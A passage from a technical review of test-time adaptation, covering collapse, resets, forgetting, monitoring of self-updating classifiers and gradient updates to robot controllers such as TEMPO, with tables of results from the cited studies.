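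The researchers used these findings to design two methods. SAR ignores images with uncertain predictions, which removes some of the images with large gradients. It also favours weights for which small changes barely affect the entropy. SAR² adds penalties for inequity and correlated features. When the group-norm network adapted to one corruption after another with images ordered by class, SAR averaged 27.4% accuracy, below the frozen network's 30.6%, while SAR² averaged 49.3%. Filtering out uncertain images was therefore not enough over a long run.

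### Long streams and periodic resets

A test can be too short to reveal a collapse. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually replaces another while the difficulty for a frozen ResNet-50 stays constant. They use "collapse" more broadly, for any updating network whose accuracy falls below the frozen network's. Each score is an average over nine streams.

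| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed statistics | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Recomputing the statistics was safe because nothing carries over from one batch to the next. ETA and EATA both take gradient steps to reduce entropy on selected images, but EATA also penalises changes to the weights. On an earlier benchmark a tenth as long, ETA scored 43.8% and showed no sign of breaking down. Of the seven published methods that take gradient steps, only EATA stayed above the frozen ResNet-50 on all three levels. On a vision transformer, even EATA fell below the frozen network, scoring 38.5% against 42.0% on the medium streams.

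RDumb is ETA with a reset to the original weights every 1,000 steps. The resets do little harm because ETA adapts quickly. Its accuracy on test corruptions peaked after about 200 steps, then fell more slowly than it had risen. The exact interval is not critical, since resetting every 2,000 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points in the tuning test.

RDumb beat EATA on seven of nine network designs on the medium streams, and was at most 0.4 points behind on the other two. On the hard streams, it beat EATA on only five. One design scored 8.0% there with RDumb and 9.3% when frozen, so updating can be worse than leaving a model frozen, even with regular resets.

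### Choosing when and what to reset

A fixed schedule can reset a network that is adapting well, or leave a collapsing one uncorrected for hundreds of steps. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) instead resets the network when its predictions become unusually concentrated. The method averages the logits over a batch, converts them to probabilities, and compares their concentration with its running average. *RDumb++* also replaces the fixed schedule, detecting drift from changes in the entropy or distribution of the predictions.

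Lim and colleagues also reset only part of the network, starting with the layers nearest the output, where earlier studies found that damage from wrong labels begins. The further the concentration exceeds its average, the more layers the method resets. A penalty then pulls the weights that mattered most under earlier conditions back towards their averaged past values.

They tested this on Press and colleagues' streams with ROID, which continually blends the original weights into the updated ones.

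| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ROID, no resets | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID, periodic full resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID, selective resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

Choosing when to reset and how much of the network to reset both contributed. On one set of streams, the complete method scored 21.4% at the hard level. Its score fell to 17.2% with resets at fixed intervals and to 16.0% when every reset covered the whole network. When each corruption lasted for an unpredictable time, periodic resets lowered ROID's accuracy on a hard stream from 16.5% to 16.0%, while selective resets raised it to 21.6%.

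This improves on periodic resets, but mostly under the hardest conditions. On the easier streams it adds about 2 or 3 points, and on a vision transformer the gain at the hard level was only 2.4 points, from 25.7% to 28.1%. Lim and colleagues chose their settings on a small part of a hard stream, which may have favoured that level. A ResNet-50 that scores 22.2% still misclassifies nearly four in five images, and a frozen vision transformer scored 22.0% on the hard streams in Press and colleagues' tests. Better resets make updating safer, but models still need to return to their original weights.

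### Forgetting when old conditions return

A network can forget without collapsing. A surveillance camera's network might adapt to the dark every night and do worse each morning than the morning before, while still predicting all its classes. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) measures this forgetting as the average drop in performance over all earlier conditions. According to the paper, forgetting can also lead to collapse, because a network that has lost general features produces worse labels for its next updates.

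Hoang and colleagues tested recurring conditions by running RoTTA, a method with a slowly changing teacher network, through the CIFAR-10-C corruptions 20 times. It did well on the first few passes, but its error then rose above the frozen network's.

The slow teacher is part of the problem. If it keeps a share $\beta$ of its own weights at each step, as CoTTA's teacher does, the share left from the original weights after $n$ steps is $\beta^n$. With the usual $\beta$ of 0.999, that is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past versions of the student, including their errors. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) tested a teacher whose weights never change. The student can still learn from it because the two networks receive differently altered copies of each image.

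When trained with only CoTTA's training signal, the student with a slow teacher averaged 27.3% accuracy over one pass through ImageNet-C but 7.9% over 20 passes. With a fixed teacher, it averaged 28.8% over one pass and 31.3% over 20. The frozen network scored 18.0%. Four complete methods were also run with each teacher on five long tests at two batch sizes, giving 40 cases per teacher. Accuracy was at least one point below the frozen network's in 21 cases with the slow teacher and in three with the fixed teacher.

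Sójka and colleagues also counted *negative flips*, images that the original network classified correctly but the updated one got wrong. Negative flips became more common over time in most tests with slow teachers, while their rate stayed steady with fixed teachers.

Anchoring the student this way also limits what it can learn. Over 20 passes through ImageNet-C with batches of 64, CoTTA averaged 52.8% with its slow teacher and only 35.4% with the fixed one. A slower teacher, with $\beta = 0.9999$, also beat the fixed teacher over 20 passes but fell well below it when the researchers extended the test to 100. An engineer who does not know how long a system will run between resets therefore cannot use a short test to choose between them.

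PeTTA, designed by Hoang and colleagues, adjusts the strength of the anchor. It measures how far the average features for each class have moved from their original positions. When they have moved far, it slows the updates and pulls the weights back more strongly. Its results in later tests are mixed. PeTTA scored 13.4% in Sójka and colleagues' test on a constantly changing stream, where the frozen network scored 16.8%, but it scored 22.6% in Lim and colleagues' test on streams of about the same difficulty.

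Restoring the original weights recovers the original skills but discards anything useful the network has learned since. *Learn Faster and Remember More* (2025) addresses this by storing earlier versions of the network and reusing them when the current version performs poorly. Partial resets also preserve some of what the network has learned. When Lim and colleagues repeated four severe corruptions 20 times, ROID with periodic resets scored 35.6% on the first pass and 35.8% on the last. With selective resets, its score rose from 35.7% to 43.0%.

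*AcTTA* (2026) instead adjusts the response curves of the network's units, leaving the pretrained weights unchanged. It reports much less forgetting and argues that researchers should routinely test for it.

### Hostile inputs

An attacker who sends misleading inputs to a frozen classifier can make it misclassify them. If the classifier learns from those inputs, the attacker may also change its answers to other people's inputs, and the damage can continue after the attack stops. In Niu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary noisy images derailed the updates. This is only indirect evidence about deliberate attacks, but inputs chosen to derail the updates could presumably do the same.

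Ignoring uncertain predictions offers limited protection because a network can be confidently wrong about a misleading input. Resetting the weights limits how long the damage lasts, and a fixed teacher limits how far they drift. Operators can also restrict whose inputs the network learns from while still letting it answer everyone.

### Testing and monitoring a changing model

Tests before release are less informative about a network that updates itself, because its later weights depend on which inputs arrive and in what order. Two cars that leave the factory with identical networks may soon have different ones. Developers therefore have to test the update method on many long streams of inputs, as well as the network itself. Even these tests can miss failures, as ETA's success on the shorter benchmark shows.

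Operators can also monitor the network in use, but they usually have no labels with which to calculate its error. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, estimate a lower limit from its uncertainty. They count a prediction as suspicious if its uncertainty $u$, defined as one minus the confidence, exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. Some suspicious predictions are correct, so they subtract the share that were suspicious but correct on labelled images from the original distribution. For classification errors, the limit after $t$ steps is

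$$\text{average error} \geq \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} P_k(u_k > \lambda_k) - P_0(u_0 > \lambda_0 \text{ and correct})$$

where $P_k$ refers to the images at step $k$ and $P_0$ to the original distribution. If 40% of predictions in use are suspicious, and 8% were suspicious but correct on the original images, the error is at least 32%. The alarm goes off when this limit, after an allowance for chance, exceeds an upper estimate of the original error plus a tolerance, usually 5 percentage points in the experiments.

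Methods like Tent make a network more confident whether or not it is right, so a fixed threshold would soon stop working. After each update, Schirmer and colleagues run the new network on 1,000 labelled images from the original distribution and choose the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. Operators have to keep these images for as long as the network is in use.

The method guarantees that the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays within a set limit, which was 20% in the experiments, but not that it will catch every failure or catch one quickly. The guarantee holds only if the test images are independent, and consecutive video frames are usually very similar.

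The method also assumes that if the share of suspicious but correct predictions is higher in use than on the original images, the increase is no larger than the share of confident mistakes, which uncertainty misses. Otherwise the calculated lower limit could be higher than the true error. Checking this requires labels from the test stream. Schirmer and colleagues had such labels in their experiments and found that the assumption held for the updating networks, apart from slight violations early in some runs.

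The monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps when four update methods were run on ImageNet images with severe noise. It raised no alarm on unaltered images, or on satellite images for which the error rose but remained acceptable. It also detected a collapse that the researchers deliberately caused by running Tent with a very high learning rate. A collapsed network can be very confident, but it is also wrong on nearly all the labelled images, so the recalculated threshold marks almost every prediction as suspicious.

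A long period of good performance can delay the alarm, because the monitor averages the error over the whole time since release. Suppose a network has an error of 20% and the alarm level is 25%. If the error jumps to 99.9% after 1,000 steps, the average takes another 67 steps to pass 25%, but if the jump comes after 10,000 steps, it takes another 668, even if the monitor measures every error exactly. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may be too long where a late warning does much more harm than a false one, and suggest accepting more false alarms to detect failures faster.

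## Updating a controller by gradient while it runs

A bad update to a controller immediately changes its actions, which determine its next training data, whereas a classifier's mistakes affect only the labels it assigns. A controller's data are also less varied, because a few seconds of walking produce hundreds of nearly identical sensor readings. The reward used in training is often unavailable too, since a simulator can score every step exactly but a robot in a warehouse usually has no way to measure the reward. Gradient updates therefore need a substitute signal, as they do in perception.

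### Predicting its own commands

An early method gave the controller a side task, as test-time training does for classifiers. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) trained networks to infer, from the camera images before and after a movement, which command had caused it. The robot's own commands serve as the labels, so no manual labelling is needed. Predicting the next image's features from the command would have worked less well, because the network could get a perfect score by giving every image the same features.

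While the controller ran, the network took one gradient step on the side task after every action. Each step changed the early layers that the side task shared with the policy, but not the later layers that choose actions. With these updates, a real robot arm pushed a cube to its target in 88% of 25 runs on a patterned tablecloth, compared with 64% without them. In simulation, the updates raised the success rate from 48% to 76% when the researchers changed the cube, the arm's mounting and the arm's speed together.

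The side task mattered a great deal. In a maze with unfamiliar lighting, updating on command prediction lowered the average score from 239 to −460, while updating on predicting how far an image had been rotated raised it from −84 to 312. Hansen and colleagues suggest that command prediction suits motor control and rotation prediction suits tasks that require understanding a scene. An engineer has to choose the side task before release, and without a reward the robot cannot detect a wrong choice.

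### Learning from measured motion

Comparing predicted with measured motion gives a signal that is closer to the task. *Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to learn the difference between a quadrotor's measured acceleration and the acceleration predicted by a simple physics model. It added this correction to a simulator and retrained the policy there every five seconds while the quadrotor kept flying. The simulator can calculate a reward, so the policy can again be trained on one, although the reward is only as accurate as the corrected physics.

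The table gives the average hovering error in simulation, in metres. DATT is a policy with fixed weights that estimates the disturbance during flight. It was trained on disturbances of up to 1 m/s² along each axis.

| Disturbance along each axis | Original policy, frozen | DATT | Policy with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.128 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 m/s² | 0.328 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| 2 m/s² | 1.228 | 0.231 | 0.105 |

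Updating the weights brought no real advantage within DATT's training range, but outside it the updated policy had less than half of DATT's error. Under the largest disturbance, DATT crashed when the quadrotor had to follow a circle or a figure of eight, while the updated policy strayed from the path by an average of 0.35 m on the circle and 0.14 m on the figure of eight. The updates ran on a powerful desktop computer, not on the quadrotor.

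Gradient descent can also adapt a controller without changing its weights. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) uses it to adjust only a short list of numbers that describes the current physics, until a frozen model predicts the outcomes of recent actions well. The frozen policy takes this list as an input. The code in Rapid Motor Adaptation plays the same role, but a trained estimator produces that code.

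*On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the policy itself in robot arms that follow written instructions, using estimated task progress as the reward. The method judges each action only by the reward that immediately follows. The paper rejects a popular alternative that compares many sampled actions, because sampling would take too long on a working robot.

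### TEMPO

Many reinforcement-learning methods train two networks together. The *actor* chooses actions, and the *critic* predicts how much reward will follow from a given action. Engineers often discard the critic after training, but Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, keep it as a substitute for the missing reward. Their method, TEMPO, freezes the critic and changes all the actor's weights to minimise

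$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[\,Q(o_i, a_i) + \lambda\, H(Z(o_i, a_i))\,\big], \qquad a_i = \pi_\theta(o_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is a stored observation, $a_i$ is the action the actor would now take, and $Q$ is the critic's expected reward. The critic predicts a distribution of possible rewards, $Z$, and $H$ is the entropy of that distribution. TEMPO raises the entropy of the critic's predictions, whereas Tent lowers the entropy of a classifier's. Without this increase, the actor might settle on actions that the critic rates highly and confidently only because they are unfamiliar.

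TEMPO also stores up to 16,000 observations, favouring those with low predicted reward, such as those recorded when a foot slips. Every 128 control steps, it draws about 2,000 of them and takes one small gradient step.

The researchers tested two four-legged robots, the Go1 and Go2, and a humanoid, the G1, in simulation. The shifts were slippery ground, rocky ground, a weight on one calf and a weight on the torso. In the main tests, the policies had trained without domain randomization and only on flat ground, where the Go2's policy scored 25.6.

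| Go2 condition | Frozen | Critic's estimate only | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg on calf | 15.3 | 16.5 | 17.9 |
| 5 kg on calf | 13.0 | 14.4 | 16.0 |
| 5 kg on torso | 17.5 | 19.7 | 21.5 |
| 7.5 kg on torso | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| Rocks up to 7.5 cm | 14.0 | 16.6 | 18.0 |
| Rocks up to 10 cm | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |

On the Go2, TEMPO scored higher than the frozen policy in every condition, but its score fell almost as steeply with increasing severity. When rock size increased from 7.5 cm to 10 cm, the frozen policy lost 7.0 points and TEMPO lost 6.5. TEMPO recovered about half of the points lost to the 5 kg torso weight, but only about a quarter of those lost to the largest rocks.

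The humanoid benefited more. When its torso weight increased from 2 to 5 kg, the frozen policy's score fell from 21.3 to 10.0, while TEMPO's fell from 24.5 to 18.5. Most of TEMPO's advantage at 5 kg came from the critic's estimate, which gave a score of 17.4 without the entropy term or the selective memory.

TEMPO also improved a policy that already used Rapid Motor Adaptation when loads and friction were outside that policy's training ranges. This agrees with the quadrotor results. Adapting through activations works well in conditions like those in training, and changing the weights can further improve performance outside those conditions.

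The researchers strapped weights to two legs of a real Go2 and ran the adaptation once, for four minutes, using only the robot's own processor. The robot's average score for how closely it followed speed commands over three-second runs rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of a possible 150, and the score improved for all five commands. The gain is modest, and the robot could already walk with the weights attached, so the test does not show that TEMPO can prevent a fall.

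Alfarra and colleagues also tested for forgetting. They steadily increased the load on the simulated Go2's calf or torso while the policy adapted, then removed the load and stopped the updates. The adapted policy immediately walked on flat ground as well as the original. Pulling the network's weights back towards the original policy during adaptation, which some classifiers need, only lowered the scores under load. The result is encouraging, but it covers two kinds of shift and a limited amount of adaptation.

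The critic is also a frozen network, so it can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs in the same ways as any other. For example, if its output reverted to a constant, it would give the actor no direction in which to improve. The researchers acknowledge that adaptation may suffer if the critic is badly wrong under the new conditions.

### Losing the ability to learn

We can learn little from four minutes of updates about a robot that keeps learning for weeks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues studied much longer training on a simulated four-legged "ant" in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). Every 2 million steps, they set the friction between its feet and the floor to a random value between 0.02 and 2.00. Unlike the robots above, the ant received its reward throughout.

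With PPO, the ant walked well until the first change in friction and then did worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance collapsed after rising for about 3 million steps, and by 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Researchers typically stop such experiments at around 3 million steps, so they would not see the decline.

Part of the failure came from the optimizer, Adam, whose usual settings can turn one sudden large gradient into a very large weight change. Better settings slowed the decline considerably but did not stop it.

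The remaining decline is loss of plasticity. One likely mechanism is that ReLU units die. A dead unit outputs zero for every input, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent can no longer change its incoming weights. In a long series of digit-recognition tasks, up to 25% of the units died, the weights grew, and more of the units became redundant. These changes accompany loss of plasticity but may not fully explain it. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) points out that researchers have found exceptions to every proposed cause.

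Dohare and colleagues designed *continual backpropagation* to replace units that have stopped being useful. It tracks the utility $u$ of each unit as a running average:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$

where $h$ is the unit's output and $w_k$ are its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.3 contributes $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, while a dead unit contributes nothing. From time to time, the algorithm gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit does not disturb the network's output. It then protects the unit from replacement while it learns. In the ant's networks, which had 256 units per layer, this replaced about one unit per layer every 39 updates.

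With continual backpropagation and a slight pull of all weights towards zero, the ant recovered after each change in friction, with little or no loss of plasticity. With constant friction, it kept improving for all 50 million steps. A stronger pull without continual backpropagation also preserved plasticity, but it kept the weights so small that the ant never settled into a very good gait.

The algorithm does not address forgetting. It measures how useful a unit is on current data, so it may replace a unit the ant would need if friction returned to an earlier level.

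Resetting the whole network restores plasticity more thoroughly, but it puts an untrained network in control. In simulated tasks, performance collapsed after such resets. Maheshwari and colleagues avoid this by using two networks. One controls the robot while the other learns from the same experience, and after a reset they swap roles, so a newly reset network never acts. Over a million steps, average performance was about 12% higher than with ordinary resets.

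### Gradual change and noisy sensors

Protecting what a controller has already learned can matter more than preserving its ability to learn. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) trained simulated humanoids and other bodies whose mass drifted up and down. Methods that protected old learning did better than resetting the last layer or continual backpropagation, which failed completely on the humanoid.

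The most effective protection came from a model of biological synapses. Each weight $u_1$ has a chain of slower copies. With just one copy, $u_2$, the two pull on each other after every gradient step:

$$\Delta u_1 = \frac{g}{C_1}(u_2 - u_1), \qquad \Delta u_2 = \frac{g}{C_2}(u_1 - u_2)$$

Let $C_1 = 1$ and $C_2 = 8$. If a single gradient step raises $u_1$ by 1 and nothing reinforces the change, $u_1$ and its slow copy both settle at 0.11, so a brief disturbance leaves only a small trace. If later steps keep pushing in the same direction, the slow copy gradually follows. Chains with at least six slower copies worked better than a chain with three. The best results came from applying the chains to a network that predicts features of future states and calculates the expected reward from them.

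This is consistent with the ant experiment. Chua and colleagues trained for 2 million steps, the point at which friction first changed in the ant experiment, so serious loss of plasticity may not have had time to develop. The masses also returned to earlier values, which makes old learning useful again. When the changes did not repeat regularly, the gains on the humanoid were smaller. Chua and colleagues did not measure plasticity directly, so they cannot rule out that it also declined.

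In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) measured plasticity by testing how quickly a network could fit small random changes to its own outputs. They trained simulated robots for a million steps with random noise in their sensors or commands. Periodic resets helped on the two harder tasks, and the overall advantage of resetting grew with sensor noise. But in the worst failure, a four-legged robot learning to run with very noisy sensors, the main problem was that the critic's estimates grew out of control.

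This can happen because a critic learns partly from its own predictions. Its target for one state is the immediate reward plus a slightly reduced estimate of the next state's value. Suppose every reward is zero, and a critic with a single weight $w$ estimates the current state's value as $w$ and the next state's as $2w$. The correct weight is 0, but with a reduction factor of 0.99 the target is $1.98w$, so each update on this pair of states moves $w$ further from zero. Adaptation collapse involves the same kind of feedback loop. TEMPO avoids the loop by freezing the critic, but the critic then never learns about the new conditions.

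Estimates did not grow this way on the humanoid walking task, although many runs failed there too. Unstable estimates are therefore a serious risk under noise, but not the only reason training fails.

### Updates and falls

*SafeFall* (2025) describes a fall detector for humanoids that raised the alarm an average of only 0.41 seconds before the robot hit the ground. The table compares this with the updating methods, converting all times and step counts at 50 control steps per second, the rate used on the real quadrotors and the Go2.

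| Event | Control steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid hits the ground after the alarm | 20 | 0.41 seconds |
| Quadrotor policy adapts (2 to 3 updates) | 500–750 | 10–15 seconds |
| TEMPO has enough data for its first update | about 2,000 | 40 seconds |
| TEMPO finishes adapting on the real Go2 | 12,000 | 4 minutes |
| Ant's friction changes | 2,000,000 | 11 hours |

With TEMPO, the robot spends the first 40 seconds collecting observations, so a faster processor would not shorten that time. Smaller batches also worked in simulation and would let the updates start sooner, though with noisier gradients. The method of Hansen and colleagues updates after every action, so it could take about 20 gradient steps during a fall. But each step is small, and the method's advantage grew as the steps accumulated. During the same fall, Rapid Motor Adaptation would revise its estimate of the physics about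 four times.

The real quadrotors and the Go2 had time for gradient updates because their original policies kept them flying or walking while the updates took effect.
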